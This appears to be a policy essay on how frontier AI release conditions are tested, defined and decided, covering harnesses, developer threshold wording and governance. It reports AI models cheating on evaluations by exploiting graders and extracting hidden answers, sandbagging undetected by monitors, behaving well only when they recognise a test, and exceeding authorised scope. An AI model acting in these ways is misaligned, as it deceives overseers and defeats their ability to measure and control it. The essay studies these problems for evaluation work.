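| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

No release condition depends on ARC-AGI-3. But if a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent, Astra would have crossed that threshold in every Provider Adapter run and in no Standard run. Reasoning effort barely changed the score under the Provider Adapter, but under the Standard harness the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. The lowest score came at low effort rather than with reasoning turned off, so a tester can't assume that more effort will always raise the score.

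ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its own company's features. For a capability condition, the Provider Adapter result matters more, since people who misuse a model will use whatever features help them. Comparing models using scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with a score of 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8 came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7.

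Companies that share a threshold need to measure against it in the same way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold and a common measurement procedure, partly because companies often rely on internal tests that make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The harness is one part of elicitation. Under METR's template for pre-frontier developers, elicitation as a whole should match what a malicious actor with full access to the model's weights and code might attempt. The tester may have to train the model further so that it attempts harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools, or have several copies work together.

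Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting the prompts until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the score may not carry over to new ones. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final score. This makes the final score less precise. Out of 1,000 questions, only 200 to 300 would count towards it, and the confidence interval would be about twice as wide as if all of them did.

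### How to score cheating

A model can pass a task without having the ability the task is supposed to measure. It may find the answer online, for example, or exploit a bug in the grading software. The tester then has to decide how much the pass counts as evidence of that ability.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

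| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Counting an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success may credit the model with software skills it doesn't have, although finding the exploit is also a skill and matters for cybersecurity. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. METR usually counts them as failures, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. If the threshold had been 40 hours, whether the model met it would have depended on the scoring rule.

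Models cheat on tests often enough that a release condition should specify how to score cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports attempts by every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI also found that the models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI manually reviews the transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

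Successful cheating seems to be much rarer, at least on some benchmarks. In its own logs, NIST found that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench and 0.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Errors of that size would rarely change whether a model is judged to meet a threshold. Cheating changed METR's result so much because it affected the long tasks, which largely determine a strong model's time horizon.

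### Models that recognise a test

As xAI conceded, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It could look safer than it is by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving well only in situations it recognises as tests.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without those systems detecting it. The finding does not show that Astra does this unprompted. Astra also mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests did "not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, according to Transformer, a news site that covers AI.

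This makes good scores hard to interpret. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be better behaved, and OpenAI says it changed Astra's training for that purpose. But a model that behaved well only in tests would also draw fewer flags, and OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

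More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. More trials reduce sampling error, but if the model has adopted a single policy of behaving well in tests, repeating them reveals little more about how it behaves elsewhere. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. METR may become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection, which would make their better safety scores less informative.

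### Training to the test

A developer can also improve a score by training the model on the test questions or on very similar material. Under a capability condition, a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, which leads to unnecessary safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse the particular requests in a safety test looks safer than it is, which leads to its release under a safety condition.

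Benchmark prompts can be quite different from real queries. Kaur compared the wording of two popular sets of harmful requests with that of 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. A low failure rate on a benchmark is therefore evidence of a low rate in real use only if there is some reason to think the two rates are correlated. Most of the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent actual attackers.

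Developers and governments have started to use newer or hidden test material. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because earlier exposure to old flaws might have affected the scores, OpenAI built another version of the benchmark from material dated June to August 2026. In its jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, though it will start with models that interpret images. Hidden questions prevent memorisation, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested.

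### Margins and combined evidence

A decision is possible despite these problems. An engineer who is unsure of a beam's exact strength can still approve a bridge if the load will be far below the lowest plausible strength. Karnofsky's buffer provides a similar safety margin by requiring safeguards before a model reaches the tripwire.

The margin must cover sampling error, any capabilities that better elicitation might reveal, and improvements between one test and the next. METR's template limits those improvements by requiring new tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has been trained with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. Elicitation is harder to allow for. A margin of ten percentage points would cover the sampling error in most large benchmarks, but the change of harness raised Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

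A loose measurement can be enough when the result is far from the threshold. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes, but still judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. It had already found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose the risks in question, and it saw no change in the model's design or training that would alter that conclusion.

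METR rejected its own three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol but still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This is a reasonable use of combined evidence, though it relies on benchmark scores that METR got from OpenAI.

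Other kinds of evidence can also be much more informative than additional prompts. Kaur gives the example of an expert team that would break through an unsafe model's safeguards nine times in ten, and an acceptable model's one time in ten. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. These success rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the team's success rate against unsafe models by testing the team on a model already known to be unsafe. A team that breaks through the safeguards of acceptable and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence of whether a model is unsafe, however high its success rate.

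Combining evidence works best when the sources have different weaknesses. If the model can recognise three benchmarks as tests, all three may be wrong for the same reason. Monitoring real use or inspecting the model's internal workings may add more, even if neither produces a score to compare with the threshold. The developer also has to say beforehand how it will weigh the sources. Otherwise it can emphasise whichever result favours a release.

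## The words that define the line, and what happens when they are left undefined

Even a flawless test can't show that a model has met a condition if nobody has decided what counts as meeting it. Most release conditions depend on an ordinary word such as "significant" or "meaningful". Such words can fail in several ways, and each needs a different fix.

### Vague, ambiguous and incomplete terms

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them. That would include a model that could lead a chemistry graduate through every step and exclude one that could only tidy up her notes, but the wording doesn't settle whether it includes a model that raised her chance of success from 2 percent to 4 percent. Her chance would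 double, yet she would still almost certainly fail. Two people could agree on both figures and disagree about whether the help was significant, so a better trial wouldn't resolve the question. Someone has to choose a line, as Google did for cyberattacks by setting its threshold at help that could cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025).

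An ambiguous term has two readings, and both may be precise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that the phrase was ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later it chose the rate of improvement. Ambiguity is usually the easiest fault to fix, because the drafter only has to say which meaning was intended.

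An incomplete term omits something the reader needs, such as a comparison, a population or a period of time. Meta's 2025 framework, quoted in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), had a tier for models that provide "significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario". Uplift is an increase, but Meta's definition of the tier doesn't specify the starting point, which could be a person working alone, with a search engine or with a rival's model. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), recalls that many companies writing these policies wanted to know whether the tests measured any risk beyond what a Google search already made possible.

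The choice of comparison matters more each year. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so a new model isn't rated as less risky because other dangerous models already exist. Meta reserved its highest tier for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If that means unique among all available tools, no model could reach the tier once one company had released a model with the same dangerous ability.

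Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. "Sufficiently" is vague and nearly circular, because the distance is sufficient when the existing safeguards are appropriate, which is what the developer was trying to find out. Anthropic's first policy had required a sixfold buffer, but the company removed it in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations couldn't yet support a precise figure. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. "Sufficiently" was arguably a more honest description of what Anthropic could measure, but outsiders could no longer check whether a model met the requirement.

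"Novel" is ambiguous as well as vague. A novel weapon could be an agent nobody has ever made, a known agent with a new property, or a new way of spreading a known one.

### "Intolerable" in the Seoul commitments

Newman and colleagues recount that companies at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk "with input from trusted actors". They also describe a white paper from their own centre at Berkeley that looks for the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". "Severe" and "adequately" are vague, and "deemed" doesn't specify who decides.

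An undefined term can be useful in a joint statement because companies that disagree about the limit can all sign it and fill in the details later. They filled in those details very differently. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

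None of these definitions includes a probability, so none is a full risk threshold. Newman and colleagues think companies should not define the word on their own, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set and check the thresholds.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times. The company worries that models that speed up AI research could bring on every other danger faster than anyone can prepare.

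| Version of the policy | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance" AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research. Higher level: dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same idea, with progress defined as aggregate AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
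| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress for reasons plausibly due to automation, with further acceleration likely |

The March 2025 wording was easy to picture because it described a job, that of a junior researcher. Anthropic surveyed its own staff to help judge whether a model could do that job. Staff know what a junior researcher does, and they see the model's failures as well as its successes. But each of them has to decide how much supervision a junior researcher normally gets, and whether a model that does nine-tenths of the work has automated it. They also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

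In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required a written case on the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible solution, because an undefined term does less damage if the developer takes most of the precautions before deciding whether the term applies.

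Under version 3.4, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The doubling is relative both to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and to the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the increase and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

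Even the word "double" needed a note to explain it. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9. Doubling that rate means achieving two normal years of growth in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

The ambiguity in version 3.0 mattered a great deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported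 with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. These are the employees' own estimates and may be far too high. Still, if the threshold had concerned productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it well before the autumn. On the reading Anthropic chose, the best estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold, and the confidence interval includes values on both sides of it.

The July revision also settled how to treat AI speed-ups that only offset a slowdown. Suppose that AI research gets harder, so that progress without AI tools would fall to half its former rate, and that the tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the rate is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might go on cancelling the speed-up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,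 in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". The decision is defensible, but it shows how much a definition can determine policy, since a company in this position would depend heavily on AI for its research without having crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked already crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

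Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. (Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.)

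Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research. The word "expect" also allows Anthropic to cross the threshold based on a forecast. But the distinction between a model and the company's research exposes a gap in version 3.4, which defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Several of Anthropic's commitments apply only to highly capable models. For example, it must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers one. If the company has crossed the threshold through its rate of progress but no particular model has, it is unclear which models, if any, are highly capable. Four rewrites had improved the definition of "progress" without settling whether the threshold applies to a model or to the company's research.

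### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It has put much more work into defining CB-2.

For CB-1, version 3.4 describes the people being helped, who might have an undergraduate science degree, and refers to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It does not define "significantly help" or say what the help is compared with. This matters less than it might, because Anthropic plans to keep or improve the corresponding safeguards in any case. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

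A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team could design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic uses footnotes to fill most of the gaps:

- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
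- A small number of specialists means hundreds, for example.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The harm must be comparable to that of Covid-19 or worse.

This also solves most of the problem with "novel", because the threshold now depends more on whose expertise the model replaces than on how new the weapon is.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

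These findings are consistent under the new definition, because a model could save an expert team months of work and still be unable to replace a specialist the team lacks. In March 2025, though, Anthropic described its higher weapons threshold as the ability to "substantially uplift" the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. A reader who applied that description to the June finding could easily conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed the line. Anthropic may well be right that substitution is the better test, since almost any good research tool gives an expert team some uplift. But the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company corrected a poor definition or moved a threshold that its next model was about to reach. Publishing a verdict under both definitions would have made that easier to judge.

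CB-2 also shows that a precise definition can be very hard to test. The control group in Karnofsky's ideal trial would have to be teams with a world-leading specialist. Few specialists would be available, and the closest safe task might not closely resemble the dangerous one. Anthropic has reduced the disagreement over what CB-2 means, but someone still has to estimate whether a model meets it.

### How well developers define their terms

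*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers were from SaferAI, which has rated companies' risk management before. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process, with equal weight on each of the four areas. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

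Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The companies did worst at analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes defining thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on stating capability thresholds as numbers, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10 percent on numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

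OpenAI was a partial exception on capability thresholds. One of its self-improvement thresholds is met when a generational model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. This wording includes a comparison, an example and a duration, although "several" is a little vague. A developer whose rate of progress had doubled would be at Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase.

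The scores have important limits. The researchers graded only the frameworks, so a company could do well with a detailed document that it ignored, or badly despite good practices if its document was thin. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could get credit for a clear capability threshold that was much too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been replaced.

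The researchers' own scale is also vague in places. A company gets 25 percent when it has "partially addressed" a criterion and 50 percent when it has "moderately addressed" it, and the researchers accept that reasonable graders could disagree about which applies. The low scores for numerical safeguard standards are hard to reconcile with xAI's 1 in 20 limit on restricted questions. But the researchers published a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the point of disagreement. Few developers publish their reasons when they apply their own vague terms.

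### The case for rules and the case for standards

Lawyers have long argued about how precise a requirement should be. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do it in advance for a rule, while a judge does it after the event for a standard. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, so it is the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

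Rules are also easier to enforce. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late. If it had promised to test "regularly", it would have had no breach to report. The episode also shows a drawback of rules, because Anthropic had used the extra days to get better results from its tests, and meeting the deadline might have made the evaluation worse. The company later extended the interval to six months.

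Anthropic's other early rules had similar problems. It had planned to define its tests in advance, but came to think that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also thought its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. With a precise line, a developer also knows how close it can go, as when Grok 4.1 came in one percentage point under xAI's limit on dishonesty.

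These are good reasons to prefer a standard, as Anthropic largely has since version 3.0. For most of its thresholds, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and says that third parties should probably judge whether arguments are adequate. Until they do, the standard depends heavily on the good faith of the company applying it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that "the central principle is trust", because the test is flexible and Anthropic can change the text at any time.

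In law, a standard becomes more precise with use, because judges publish their reasons and later judges follow them. "Reasonable" speed means something definite to a court that has decided hundreds of cases. AI developers publish some of their reasoning in system cards, but no outside body is building up a set of decisions that developers must follow. Kaplow's reasoning supports using a standard for major releases, because they are rare and differ from one another, but this conclusion assumes that someone independent is available to apply the standard.

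Ayobami proposes something in between. Regulators would list examples of what a model at each level of risk can do, such as making a research team more than twice as fast at producing state-of-the-art capabilities. A model would belong to a level if it could do any of the things listed there, or something unlisted of equal complexity or consequence. People could still argue about what counts as "equal", but they would have concrete cases to compare. Regulators could also add examples as new disputes arose.

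A developer can write clearer terms when it wants to measure its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to find ways around the company's own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The goal specified the comparison group, a deadline of 1 January 2027 and a method, a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared it complete in October, after testing an automated system against the results of bounties run between April and September. The report had to establish that the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". That phrase is vague, but an outsider with both sets of findings could probably judge whether the goal was met.

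### Redrafting one clause

Suppose a developer promises that "we will not release a model that often exceeds its authorisation". The concern is real, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But the promise has all the faults described above. "Authorisation" could mean written permissions or whatever the user would have agreed to if asked. "Often" is vague, and incomplete because it has no unit. The promise also does not specify which version of the model counts or whether a trial with a few customers is a release.

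The developer could begin by defining the event:

> An excess is any attempt, successful or not, to read, change or reach something that the written permissions for the task do not cover.

An outsider who has the list of permissions and a log of the model's actions can now check most cases. But someone has to write the permissions for every test task, in more detail than ordinary users would. Under the definition, opening a public manual on an unlisted website also counts the same as breaking into a server. It also doesn't cover a model that deletes a folder it had permission to edit. To avoid holding back a model over trivial cases, the developer could count only serious excesses, meaning attempts to change data, obtain passwords, disable monitoring or enter another system without permission. That rule would allow the release of a model that reads private files without changing them.

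"Often" needs a unit, because a rate that seems low per action can add up to many cases a day. If a model commits a serious excess once in every 100,000 actions, and a task involves 1,000 actions, it does so in about 1 percent of tasks. If customers give it 10,000 such tasks a day, about 100 of them will include a serious excess. Counting by task seems best, because a task is what a customer hands over and because longer tasks give the model more opportunities to commit an excess. But a developer could lower its rate by splitting long tasks into short ones, so the clause also has to specify how long a task is.

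The developer can choose a limit, for example fewer than 1 task in 1,000, and require the 95 percent upper bound to be below it. By the rule of three, a model must complete about 3,000 tasks without a serious excess to pass. With 5,000 tasks, it can have one and still pass. Such a test can delay a release unnecessarily. A model whose true rate was 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the limit, would fail the 5,000-task test about one time in four. With 10,000 tasks, it could have up to four serious excesses and still pass, and the chance of wrongly holding it back would fall to about one in twenty, but the test would take twice as much computing and checking.

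The tasks should resemble real work, so the developer could draw them at random from its employees' recent use of AI agents. This makes it harder to train the model on the test, but the developer has to recreate each task's setting safely, and its employees may ask for different things than its customers do. The developer must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards that block forbidden actions. They should probably be off because the promise is about the model, although some models that would be safe with their safeguards on will then fail.

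Finally, the clause needs a date and some evidence for outsiders. If the developer must test the exact version it releases, even a small repair means a new test, which could discourage useful repairs. If it publishes only the totals, outsiders have to trust its counting. Giving a reviewer the logs solves this, at some risk to confidential information and security. With these choices made, the clause might read:

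> We will not give anyone outside the company access to a model unless we have tested that version within the previous 30 days. The test must use at least 5,000 tasks of at least 1,000 actions each, drawn at random from our employees' use of AI agents in the past three months. The model must have the tools that customers will have, with blocking safeguards switched off. A serious excess is any attempt, successful or not, to change data, obtain passwords, disable monitoring or enter another system when the task's written permissions do not allow it. The one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of tasks with a serious excess must be below 1 in 1,000. We will publish the number of tasks and serious excesses, and give an outside reviewer the permissions and complete logs.

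An outsider could apply this clause in nearly every case, though there would still be disputes, such as when a model with permission to repair a program changed a settings file that other programs also used. The clause also includes no reason for choosing 1 in 1,000. A model given a million tasks a day could stay within the limit and still commit serious excesses in nearly 1,000 of them, so a developer that wanted to keep the daily number down would have to tighten the limit as usage grew.

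## Who decides that a condition has been met

Someone has to decide unclear cases, such as whether a model that changed a shared settings file met the condition, and at most developers that person works for the company that wants to release the model. A release decision involves four powers: running the test, deciding whether the result meets the condition, authorising the release, and overruling whoever authorised it. In most arrangements for outside testing so far, outsiders have run tests while the company has kept the other three powers.

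### Inside the developers

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. The officer also interprets the policy, and therefore helps to decide what "significantly help" means, whether a model does it, and whether to release the model.

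The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above the chief executive and the officer. The trust began with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic gave it the power to elect a majority of the board within four years, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Both bodies normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have to approve the Risk Report only if marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose, plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. A second opinion is useful here because every developer can cite the others' models to justify its own at the same time. But the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, and the people who draft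 the report can influence that judgment by how they write it.

A finding that the risk is too high doesn't necessarily stop a release either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptable even when it decides to proceed.

The closest thing to a release condition in the current policy applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic decides each of these points itself, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this situation.

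Outside reviewers can criticise these judgements. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and sees the report with almost nothing removed. However, it receives the report at about the same time as the board and has 30 days to comment, so the chief executive and the officer have usually decided before it responds. METR's review of 5 November, for example, concerned the models of mid-July.

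At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive or his delegate decides. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI first runs evaluations with threshold scores set in advance, but its finding also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including expert probing and third-party evaluations.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In its November post, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. But the committee can also require further safeguards, up to and including halting a release, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

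Even a strong veto is of little use if the company can interpret a condition as unmet. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level in cybersecurity, and safety experts said OpenAI had failed to put the required safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that it owed those safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model hadn't demonstrated such autonomy. OpenAI had written the phrase, and it also interpreted it and judged whether the model had the ability. The question arose again in July, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), because the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days.

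A company also controls the people who run its tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

Google DeepMind's internal reviewers have a clearer veto, because they must accept the safety case first, but it is less clear who they are. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company listed three internal councils as examples, including the AGI Safety Council, but did not commit to using any of them.

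Most other developers disclose even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and only Anthropic, which scored 75 percent, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These gaps are harder to excuse than weak risk estimates, because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to make someone responsible for refusing approval.

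### Government testers and embedded evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers give it access. It can publish its findings, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically. He also notes that a developer can withdraw from the arrangement at any time.

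On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. He also wanted companies, and then countries, to coordinate on the pace of development. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else and said it would give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

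OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

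thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but says that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in an NPR report reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. According to her, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

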